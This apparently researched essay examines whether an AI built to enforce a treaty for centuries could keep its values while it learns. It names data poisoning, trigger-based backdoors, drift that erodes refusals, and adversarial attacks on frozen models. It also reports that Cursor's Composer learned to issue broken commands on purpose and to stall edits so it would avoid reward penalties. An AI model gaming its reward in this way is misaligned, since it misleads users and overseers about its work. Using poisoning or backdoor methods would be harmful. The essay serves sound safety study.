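# Continual learning and data poisoning in AI built to enforce values for centuries

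## What a value-enforcing AI is and why learning puts it at risk

A value-enforcing AI, or enforcer, is a hypothetical AI system with the power and the task of upholding a fixed set of values or rules for a very long time, perhaps centuries or far longer. The idea comes from writing on the long-term future, where the rules might be a constitution, a religious duty or a ban on some class of weapons.

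Suppose a treaty bans biological weapons for 300 years. The states that sign it do not trust each other's inspectors, so they hand enforcement to an AI. The enforcer reads inspection reports, shipping records and the scientific literature, decides which laboratories need a visit, and can cut off supplies to any that break the ban. The text of the treaty stays the same for the whole period, but language and technology will change greatly. Three hundred years ago "virus" was a word for venom, and no drafter could have listed gene synthesis among the activities to watch. The enforcer will face changes of that size, as well as people who want the banned weapons and have three centuries to work out how to get past it.

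In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case that such a system could exist. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, people could store a detailed specification of almost any values without loss, and could build institutions out of AI systems that would competently pursue those values for millions of years, perhaps trillions. One of their examples is a permanent weapons ban. They say little about whether anyone would build such an institution, a question that Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and William MacAskill had already taken up, and they do not recommend building one. They write that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but that some stability may be needed to keep bad values out for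 good.

"AGI and Lock-in" expresses more confidence that values can be stored than that AI systems would go on acting on them. With error correction and enough copies, it argues, a file can survive almost anything short of a worldwide disaster or deliberate destruction. But an AI that enforces anything has to learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb. If its values sit in the same tangle of heuristics as its knowledge, as human values seem to, new experience might shift them. The paper proposes safeguards, such as consulting a freshly reset copy of the original system, and judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift. It concedes, however, that it has no argument that rules out every source of drift.

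### Weights, training and deployment

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs are useful. Developers then train the model further to make it behave appropriately. The period of use that follows is called deployment.

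The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because freezing stops the weights from changing before the tests begin, people use the same model that passed the tests, and the results hold until the next version.

A system can adapt even if its weights don't change. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fully frozen system and adds three levels of continual learning, based on what changes.

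| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | In the treaty case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | The enforcer judges every shipping record as if it were the first |
| Within a session | The text the model is working with | Until the session ends | Page 3 of a laboratory's file affects how the enforcer reads page 90 |
| External memory | Stored notes and documents | Until somebody deletes them | A note about a company that lied in 2140 is still there in 2190 |
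| In the weights | The network itself | Until later training alters it | The enforcer absorbs a century of new biology and no longer needs the notes |

They write *z* for the system's internal state after a given number of turns and sessions, and *x* for an input. The output is drawn from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* never changes, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers no matter who asks it or when. At the other levels, *z* retains traces of past experience, so two copies of one system can come to behave differently because they interacted with different people.

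Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" only if it does not adapt at all. Most people use the word more loosely, for any model whose weights no longer change, even if it reads new text or keeps notes. From here on, "frozen model" has that looser meaning, and "continual learning" on its own means lasting change to the weights.

The difference between notes and weights matters a great deal for safety. If a system retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete the document. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post, there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights, and the weights that hold safe conduct aren't separate from the rest. The enforcer therefore stores what it learns about virology in the same weights as what it learns about the treaty's purpose.

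### What can go wrong when the weights change

A network that keeps training needs both stability and plasticity, and more of one tends to mean less of the other. Stability is the ability to keep what it has learned, so that after an update on gene synthesis, the enforcer still recognises an old-fashioned fermenter as a possible weapons plant. Plasticity is the ability to learn new things, such as how to recognise the gene synthesiser. When stability fails badly, a network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw this in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer it has become no easier to avoid in large ones. Networks can also suffer loss of plasticity, in which long training leaves them less and less able to learn anything.

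Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed also think an agent has to keep learning, because the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations always need updating. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a much-praised recent method from Google was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

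An enforcer could keep all its knowledge and still come to pursue the wrong goals. Value drift is an unintended change in the goals or dispositions that a system acts on. Suppose member states rate the enforcer after each inspection, and the ratings are used to train it. Because states dislike inspections, after forty years of updates the enforcer might order half as many, even though the treaty had not changed and nobody had planned the reduction.

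In data poisoning, somebody deliberately places harmful examples in the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. A government that wants a certain toxin could pay for several hundred articles that describe it as a routine vaccine ingredient, then wait for the model to learn from them in its next update. A backdoor, which often results from such poisoning, is harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. An enforcer with a backdoor might clear any cargo whose papers contain a particular misspelling but handle every other cargo correctly, including all those in its tests.

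Drift and poisoning can both weaken an AI's refusals. The Oxford Martin post describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights update according to what satisfies its users. Users object when it refuses a request, and many of them turn out to be honest security professionals. Over thousands of exchanges, CodeBot refuses less and less, though nobody has attacked it. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a hostile counterpart, in which an attacker gradually weakens a model's safety refusals through a series of harmless-looking requests for chemistry tutoring. Both are thought experiments, and neither shows how often such things happen.

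Accidental and deliberate shifts still call for different defences. An accidental shift goes wherever the data happen to push it, so a broad set of tests has a fair chance of catching it. An attacker who knows the tests will look for a shift that they miss. Pacchiardi and colleagues also allow that the learning system itself might cause a shift by steering its own training. An enforcer that chooses which laboratories to inspect partly chooses what it will learn from.

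### The attacker

In the treaty case, the attacker is an outsider. It cannot edit the weights or rewrite the treaty, so it has to poison whatever the enforcer learns from.

A smuggler who poisons the data the enforcer learns from needs only one backdoor for one kind of cargo, and the enforcer can stay strict with everyone else. A state that regrets signing the agreement wants to change what the enforcer counts as a "weapon" until the state's own programme is no longer included. An opponent who can do neither might try to make the enforcer so erratic that the signatories switch it off.

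Anyone can add to public text, but each contribution is a tiny share of what people write. User feedback gives an attacker more direct influence, since the system learns from it which actions to repeat. Transformer remarks that bad actors could easily turn a model racist if it updated with every piece of feedback. Field reports are the hardest source for an attacker to corrupt and probably the most valuable. A bribed inspector may write only a few dozen documents, but the enforcer has reason to give them weight, and perhaps nobody else has been inside the buildings they describe.

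Long periods help the attacker, partly because they allow many attempts. Suppose that the enforcer updates once a year, that an attacker tries to poison every update, and that one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Over 300 updates, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. With monthly updates over the same period, it is about 97 per cent. This calculation treats the attempts as independent and assumes that neither side improves, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion, that society will probably settle into a stable state eventually if it has some fixed chance of doing so each year.

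An attacker can also work slowly over centuries. Changes too small to notice in one update may add up over fifty, and a state or movement can plant material that takes effect long after the people who wrote it have died. An attacker who obtains two successive versions of the enforcer can compare them to work out what the new data did, or can train a similar model and practice on it.

Defenders have the harder claim to prove. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that a single path is enough to show that a learning system can reach a dangerous state, but showing that it cannot requires a guarantee about every state it could reach. They add that the bad behaviour may last long after the inputs that caused it have stopped.

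Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. That would deal with many threats, but it is less clear that it would stop data poisoning, which requires no factory or army, only a piece of writing placed where the enforcing AI will learn from it. The institution could try to police all writing, but that would be a much broader form of control than a weapons ban.

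### How deployed models learn in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no leading general-purpose model is known to update its weights from live use. New weights arrive in separate releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with training data that ended in January, according to its *Claude Fable 5*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that an upgraded Fable 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists Fable 5.2. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) counted five new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks of each other.

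Between releases, the companies mostly change the text their models are given. In its June 2026 safety report on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, Anthropic describes some worse responses to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. It had largely dealt with them by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and left fixing them through training to future releases. Willison (2026) quotes a similar patch from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. It states that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June and restored it in July, and that Claude knows this "only from this notice".

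Stored memory is also widely used. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences. So the leading products already learn within a session and through external memory, but they do not learn by changing their weights. S&P Global (2026) likewise describes fixed weights as typical of systems in use. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post, companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

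The closest thing to an exception is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, then tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's code edits survived 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

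Composer also picked up two unwanted habits. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both habits and changed the rewards.

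Jackson and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring because real users want their code to work, so each attempt to cheat the reward ends up as a kind of bug report. That may well be right for a coding tool, whose users are mostly honest and respond within the hour. It applies poorly to an enforcer, because some of the people who respond to it want it to fail, and a missed weapons programme might not come to light for decades.

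More AI models may come to update their weights during use. NVIDIA has published a method for models to keep training on the text they are reading, and Google's Titans design adds a small memory network, which updates its own weights, to a frozen main model. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* discusses such results and argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than commonly assumed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. No public release has yet confirmed his prediction, though companies may have made more progress in private.

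Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count new releases as continual learning, because a developer decides on each one. Over 300 years the difference shrinks. If every release learns from whatever people have written since the last, a long series of releases exposes the enforcer to poisoned data just as live learning would. The releases do so in larger steps, however, and somebody can examine the new weights during the pause before each one.

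Opponents can tamper with the enforcer's values through the data it learns from if it updates its weights to keep up with the world, but without updates it may gradually lose the ability to recognise what the treaty forbids. Some writers would accept that risk and keep the weights frozen. Others hold that the enforcer must keep learning even if its values change, and a third group would let it learn as long as every update passes a check, for instance against a reference copy, which is a stored, unchanged version of the original model.

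## The view that the weights should stay frozen

If an enforcer's weights never change after launch, nobody can corrupt them through later training data, whereas continual learning would give an attacker another chance at every update. Frozen weights also prevent honest feedback from wearing down the enforcer's standards.

Freezing the weights also keeps old safety tests valid. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that go on learning after release, identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of such learning. This should matter a great deal to states that distrust each other, because any of them can check that the file in use is identical, bit for bit, to the file that passed the tests. Nobody knows how to check with the same certainty that two different networks have the same values.

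Most of the mechanisms for a frozen enforcer come from *AGI and Lock-in*, which presents freezing as one option among several. The paper expects a competent institution to include some systems that learn under the supervision of others. But it also suggests that an institution worried about drift should shift power from systems that have acted and learned for a long time to relatively unchanged ones. The frozen view takes this preference to its limit by giving the final say to systems whose weights never change, while allowing other systems to learn freely.

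### Keeping the file intact

The founders first have to preserve the original weights for centuries. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and overwrite any copy that differs from the majority.

Take five copies of one bit. Each has a probability of 0.001 of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and operators repair any damage at the end of the year. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies fail in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the probability is about

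10 × 0.001³ = 10⁻⁸ a year,

or three in a million over the treaty's 300 years. A single copy that nobody repaired would have about a 26 per cent chance of failing at some point in that time.

But a large model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and if each has a 10⁻⁸ chance of going wrong in a year, some 160,000 will go wrong every year. Keeping more copies solves this cheaply. With thirteen copies, the majority is wrong about a bit only if seven copies of it are wrong at once, and the expected damage drops to about one wrong bit in 36,000 years. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of copies, and error-correcting codes give the same protection with far less storage. The same approach works for computation. Operators can break a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most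 common output. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*.

All of this assumes that people notice faults and that the faults are independent. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, modelled an archive that keeps two copies of its data on disk. When silent faults (damage that nobody notices until they read the file) are the main danger, the average time until both copies are lost is roughly

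α*M*² / *D*,

where *M* is the average time before a copy suffers a silent fault, *D* is the time it takes to find and repair one, and α is 1 if faults are independent and smaller if one fault makes another more likely. With figures for a real disk drive and no checks at all, the archive had a 79 per cent chance of losing data within 50 years. Checking three times a year cut that to 0.8 per cent. Setting α to 0.1 raised it again to 7.8 per cent.

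Even an unlikely shared cause of failure can be a greater risk than independent failures. If a faulty software update sent to every site, for example, has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ruining most of the five copies, such an event is a hundred times more likely than the independent failures in the calculation above. The copies therefore need different sites, different hardware and preferably different administrators. This takes a lot of work, but people know how to do it, and storage is the strongest part of the case for freezing.

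### Resets and fresh judges

Even if every bit of its file is preserved, an AI enforcing a treaty can come to interpret the treaty differently because of what it has read. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that error correction gives no protection against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data".

Present-day models change in this way while their weights stay fixed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models, gave them a task that filled their working text, then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions shifted by 54.7 per cent. Its choices of action shifted by 40.6 per cent. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2 per cent on political questions without open persuasion, after reading texts from the opposing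 side. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to good arguments, and answering a survey question is very different from deciding to raid a laboratory. Still, an enforcer that reads for a century will meet many persuasive documents, including some written to influence it.

If accumulated text changes how a frozen system behaves, deleting that text restores the original system exactly, because the weights are unchanged. Frequent resets also help testers, who can concentrate on short inputs because the system never gets far from a state they have already examined. Resets suit routine work well. For example, an enforcer that compares shipping manifests could start afresh every morning.

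*Context Scaling* (2026) points out that poisoned summaries and memories stored outside the model can carry errors from one session to the next even when the weights stay fixed. Erasing the enforcer's notes during a reset would remove anything an attacker had slipped into them, but the enforcer would also forget the company that lied in 2140. A full reset therefore requires a trustworthy archive as well as a trustworthy model.

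For hard cases, *AGI and Lock-in* makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to start a fresh copy of the original system and let it judge. Suppose that in the treaty's 240th year a company grows living tissue that can secrete any protein its owner specifies, including toxins. The copy's weights date from before the treaty took effect. If the system spent months back then going over edge cases with the drafters, the copy knows what they meant far better than any text could record. But it has never heard of programmable tissue, so someone has to explain the tissue and two centuries of biology to it, and whoever writes that briefing has a good deal of influence over the verdict.

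The institution starts many judges and gives each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some of the judges advise on how to brief the rest. The judges then compare conclusions. If the verdict depends on whether a judge read the company's case before the inspectors' case, something has gone wrong by the judges' own standards, since they would agree that the order shouldn't matter. The institution can also give a less-informed copy a short, accurate account of what the better-informed judges want to do. If that copy is confident that they are about to break a rule it never wanted broken, the institution has reason to suspect drift.

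Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would remove much of the arbitrariness, though not all of it. It would do less against a patient liar, because if the published research on programmable tissue is fraudulent, ten summaries in ten different orders will repeat the same fraud. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also worry that if AI systems have interests of their own, constantly resetting them might be a serious wrong.

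### A weakness that every copy shares

After the judges confer, they vote. If each of five judges gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, for unrelated reasons, the majority gets only about 0.9 per cent wrong. This is why *AGI and Lock-in* recommends voting as a safeguard against drift that is effectively random.

Copies of one model rarely err for unrelated reasons, because they run on the same weights. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) includes a standard formula for this. If *N* votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

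*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ at 0.2, five judges are worth 2.8 and a thousand are worth just under five. No number of extra judges gets past five. A bigger vote among copies makes it more certain which answer the model most often gives, but it can't make that answer right.

The founders could freeze several different models instead. Software engineers have tried the equivalent by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority result. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, ran 27 independently written programs through a million tests and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the programs failed independently. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two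 or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

Voting still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 of the million tests and groups of three failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. This is decent evidence for freezing a panel of different judges rather than many copies of one judge, but it has two weaknesses. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to passages where the specification was difficult or ambiguous, and a treaty is much vaguer than the specification they used. They also drew their tests at random, whereas an attacker would look for cases on which the whole panel fails.

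Variety may also be hard to achieve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 71 language models on a public leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a panel of excellent judges might make less varied errors than a panel of mediocre ones.

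The board game Go shows clearly what an attacker can do to a fixed opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker could not read KataGo's weights, but it could submit any position to the network and see the response. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Its play was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. A vote among five identical KataGos would probably have changed little, since all five would have had the same weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the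 game records and used it unaided to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

A trick like that would work on a frozen enforcer for as long as it lasted, in every office running a copy. A smuggler with a stolen copy could practise in private for decades and make the first real attempt only when it was almost sure to succeed. The founders could keep the weights secret, but Baker and colleagues warn that over long periods secrets tend to be lost, leaked or broken. Keeping extra copies to protect the weights from accidents also gives thieves more copies to steal.

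The Go research gives only modest support to the idea that the enforcer should learn from each attack. KataGo's developers retrained it on ring positions, and in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that a retrained version never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further, using 8 per cent of the computation that had gone into the defence, and it won 92 per cent of its games. KataGo also remained beatable after nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and after its network was replaced with one of a different design. Each update did force the attacker to train again, whereas an attack that beats frozen weights keeps working. Go is a narrow game, and nobody knows how many such weaknesses an enforcer would have, so its founders would be betting that nobody finds a serious one in 300 years.

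Freezing the weights would also preserve any backdoor planted before launch, and testing might never expose it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe inputs that a system could easily recognise but testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. A model that misbehaved only when given those factors would pass every test. They suggest supervising the system whenever it recognises an input as unprecedented, and developing tools that read its internal computations directly. Freezing would at least let researchers use such tools to study the same weights for centuries.

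### Leaving the enforcer little to learn

A frozen enforcer also has to cope with a world that grows less like the one it was trained on. How far it can compensate by reading about the changes is an empirical question, but an enforcer with enough power could instead stop the world from changing.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes this in stages. At the mild end, an institution whose judges keep being unsettled by some argument stops considering it, falls back on a decision that is safe if not ideal, and uses simple AI systems to keep the judges from seeing the argument again. This seems risky when opponents are paying attention. A company that expected to lose on the merits could include a forbidden argument in its application to get the fallback decision instead.

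A stricter institution would also halt philosophy, because values that might prove incoherent under close examination can last indefinitely if nobody examines them. The strictest would halt technical progress and social change as well, so that no case comes up that the founders had not considered. The enforcer would then have almost nothing to learn, and the dilemma between learning and freezing would largely disappear. The authors are confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth in large part because they think a civilisation willing to give up growth and new technology could quite easily avoid changes in its values.

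Freezing the weights has an enormous drawback. In the treaty case, it would turn a ban on biological weapons into a ban on new biology, and people would go without whatever medicines that biology would have produced. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that a civilisation which stopped advancing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable, though that is a remote concern for a 300-year treaty.

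A more immediate difficulty is that freezing the weights is safe only if everyone else stops improving AI too. Japan, while largely isolated, almost completely suppressed guns for a time, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An enforcer with frozen weights would be similarly vulnerable to anyone who built better AI. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution that relies on less capable AI because that AI's goals are more stable may have to hold back AI development everywhere else, and watch people closely enough to do it. The states in the example only wanted somebody to inspect laboratories, but to keep their inspector's weights frozen safely by this method, they would have to let it decide what anyone may research.

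## The view that it must keep learning, even if its values change

If the states refuse to give up new research to keep a frozen enforcer safe, they could let the enforcer learn and accept that its values may change. People who lean toward this option doubt that a fixed mind could keep its position for centuries. Some of their arguments come from researchers in reinforcement learning, who think an agent must keep learning. Others come from writers on the long-term future, who think goals rarely last. Neither group had a treaty enforcer in mind, so some of their reasons may not apply to one.

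### A small agent in a big world

Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton's case for continual learning rests on what they called, in 2024, the big world hypothesis. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent is part of the world, so it is always much smaller than the world.
2. It therefore can't hold a full account of the world and has to make do with an approximation.
3. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is dealing with.
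4. That part keeps changing.
5. So an agent that stops updating its approximation will do worse than it could.

Theories of ideal agents often ignore that an agent is smaller than its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss AIXI in *Embedded Agency*. AIXI is a theoretical agent that does reasonably well in any world a computer could simulate, but no computer could run it. Such models put the agent outside its world and make it larger than that world. A real enforcer would run on computers in the same world as the smugglers.

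*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference exact by treating the world as one endless computation and the agent as a small part of it. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white squares in which each square changes according to its eight neighbours. Patterns on this grid can carry out any computation, so in principle one of them could be an agent. Its memory would be the squares it occupied, so more memory would make it bigger, but never as big as the grid.

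Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) write in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that a small agent must "ingest, retain, and eject the right information". Suppose an inspector covers a district of 10,000 laboratories with a notebook that has room for only 100. Even if no laboratory ever changes, the inspector does best by rewriting the notebook between towns.

When the world does change, the typical error of an enforcer that has stopped learning grows every year. Suppose an enforcer looks for unusual purchases of growth medium, the broth in which laboratories grow bacteria. Normal demand moves up or down at random each year, typically by 2 per cent of its level when the treaty began. An enforcer that uses last year's figure will typically be off by 2 per cent, while one that still uses the original figure will typically be off by 2√*t* per cent after *t* years, or about 35 per cent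 after 300.

But an enforcer with frozen weights could look up last year's figure. The big world argument shows that something in the agent has to keep changing, and it might be enough for its notes to change. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) count an agent as adapting whether it updates its weights or only uses feedback in its working text. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model can learn by reading.

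Lewandowski and colleagues do prove that an agent which stops learning does worse than it could, but only for an agent with an unusual goal. They call the goal interactivity and define it as

*K*(future) − *K*(future | past),

where *K*(future) is the length of the shortest program that would print everything the agent is about to see and do, and *K*(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that would print it given a record of everything so far. An agent that repeats one move forever scores close to zero, because a short program will do even without the record. An agent that moves at random also scores close to zero, because the record doesn't help. To score well, an agent has to behave in complicated ways that its past makes predictable.

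In the practical version, the score is the gap between the errors of a frozen predictor and those of one that keeps learning. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are identical and the score is zero, so an agent with this goal needs continual learning almost by definition. By contrast, the enforcer's goal is to prevent biological weapons, and it might do that while learning very little.

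If an enforcer had the power to halt change, as the strictest version of the frozen view proposes, its situation might stay mostly the same. If every laboratory used the same approved fermenter and all shipments passed through six ports, an approximation from the treaty's first year might stay accurate. The world would still be far bigger than the enforcer, but most of it would no longer matter to the job. Even then, the enforcer couldn't stop all change. It could forbid people to alter influenza, but the virus would keep mutating, and a natural outbreak in the treaty's 180th year might look a lot like an attack.

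Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction may not have to judge every borderline case as its makers would have, as long as it stops flagrant violations and rarely interferes with normal life. That seems right in a peaceful world, but riskier if opponents search for the system's mistakes, as KataGo's attackers did.

### What experience can correct

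David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton add that whatever a model has learned from people is suspect because it will include their mistakes. They imagine an AI trained on the thought of earlier ages, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago, by God 1,000 years ago and by Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People got past each of these by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an AI will have to do the same. If they are right, a frozen enforcer could end its 300-year term as far behind the science of the day as a physicist of the 1720s would be now.

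Silver and Sutton count adaptation as a safety benefit because a system that learns can adjust when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes how people live, while a fixed system can fail to detect the change. They would let the goal adapt as well. In their sketch, a neural network turns signals from the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, into a reward for the agent, and the user's satisfaction gradually adjusts that network. If an AI began to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human alarm would change its reward before it got far. They admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

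A goal that changes when people are dissatisfied suits a fitness coach better than an enforcer, because some of the enforcer's feedback would come from states that dislike inspections. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* raises the general worry that misleading feedback could move an adaptable reward further from its intended aim.

It is also hard to say what an enforcer should measure instead. Heart rates and exam results change often enough to learn from. But the absence of biological attacks doesn't show that a ban on biological weapons is working, because a government could be stockpiling pathogens for later use.

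Experience is much more useful for learning facts than for learning which purposes to pursue. A laboratory test can correct an enforcer's mistaken belief that a toxin breaks down in sunlight, but it can't show whether the treaty ought to cover that toxin. So even if Silver and Sutton are right that an enforcer has to learn from the world to stay competent, that learning won't keep its values in place.

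### Do long-lived systems rot?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that AGI could let people lock in their values indefinitely. Because people can copy software exactly, an AGI could outlive any machine it ran on. If one set of values came to dominate the world, no rival would be left to dislodge it.

The economist Robin Hanson replied the same year, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and people change their values within one lifetime. He writes that software, which is also immortal, "consistently rots".

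Software that nobody updates eventually stops working, even if every bit is intact, because the machines and file formats around it change. But repeated patching tangles the code until programmers are afraid to alter it. An enforcer with frozen weights could similarly stop working as the world around it changes, and loss of plasticity could make one that keeps learning as hard to change as heavily patched software.

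Hanson applies the same idea to politics in *Will World Government Rot?* He observes that some kinds of systems innovate and grow over time while others decay and die, and he warns that global governance may make the world system as a whole rot more. An enforcer that every state relies on would be a form of global governance, and if it rotted, there might be no other enforcer to compare it with.

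This evidence is an analogy and doesn't give a rate. Nations change their values partly because their citizens die and new ones grow up, which wouldn't happen to an AI. Hanson has also qualified his position. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he admits he had missed "the most worrisome scenario", a competent world government with bad values. He imagines it using futarchy, his proposal for letting betting markets pick the policies most likely to meet agreed targets. He thinks that targets incompatible with a collapsing civilisation might be enough to prevent the collapse. An enforcer with one concrete target, such as a world without biological weapons, looks more like this government than like a firm that has drifted from its founders' purpose.

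Hanson also objects that MacAskill's scenario requires some power with stable values to take over the world first. The only route he finds remotely plausible is a single AI that very quickly outgrows everyone else, and he doubts this will happen. This objection matters less in the treaty case, because the states hand over the power themselves.

### Why a complex agent might lose its goals

Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* begins with reasons for optimism about preserving goals. In an example he borrows from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, an arsonist wants to alter a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent will go to great lengths to prevent this, because its altered self would destroy what it now loves. Tomasik also compares a civilisation's goals to a golf ball that rolls about at random but will probably stay in a hole if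 it ever drops into one. He still leans towards thinking that preserving goals is hard.

One reason is that an AI's goals may not be stored in any particular place, a worry *AGI and Lock-in* also raises. Tomasik thinks advanced AI may turn out to be a society of interacting parts with no overall goal. The treaty's guardians could then have no file of goals to lock away. He quotes a 2018 essay in which Hanson allows that designers might keep an AI's values in small, separate, well-protected modules. Hanson thought such an AI might drift much less internally, but that competition would still change which values had influence.

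Somebody can also rewrite a computer's goals in an afternoon, whereas people everywhere share some core values, presumably in part because their brains are similar and evolve slowly. Tomasik therefore expects AGI to speed up drift unless people make vigorous efforts to prevent it. Competition between AI systems would make this worse, because it would push each system to improve itself quickly, even at some risk to its goals.

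Small risks also add up over many updates, as they do over repeated attempts at poisoning. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who concludes that an AI which alters itself a billion times without proving each change correct is guaranteed to go wrong. An enforcer that updates once a year has a much easier task. For a 99 per cent chance of keeping its goals through 300 updates, the risk at each one must be below about one in 30,000. That is demanding but not hopeless, and the figure assumes that nobody ever catches and undoes a bad change.

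Yudkowsky proposes having the AI prove that each change is safe. Tomasik doubts that this will work for networks that people can hardly interpret, and he suspects that the more a system can learn, the less anyone can prove about it. Checking is also difficult because a less intelligent version has to approve a more intelligent one. Tomasik is no more hopeful about asking a human to approve big decisions, because voters already struggle to judge which policies will get them what they want, and the questions would get harder.

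He also thinks it would be surprising if, after billions of years of life on Earth, the values of 21st-century humans were the ones that lasted. This is a fair starting point for a forecast about the next million years, but a weak one for the next 300. Jewish dietary law has lasted for more than 2,000 years, although rabbis have had to rule on many foods that its authors never saw.

### When a goal's concepts stop fitting the world

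New foods are a mild case, because everyone still agrees on what a pig is. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, its whole account of what exists. A goal that refers to things in the old ontology may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent needs a well-defined procedure for resolving it before it can plan again.

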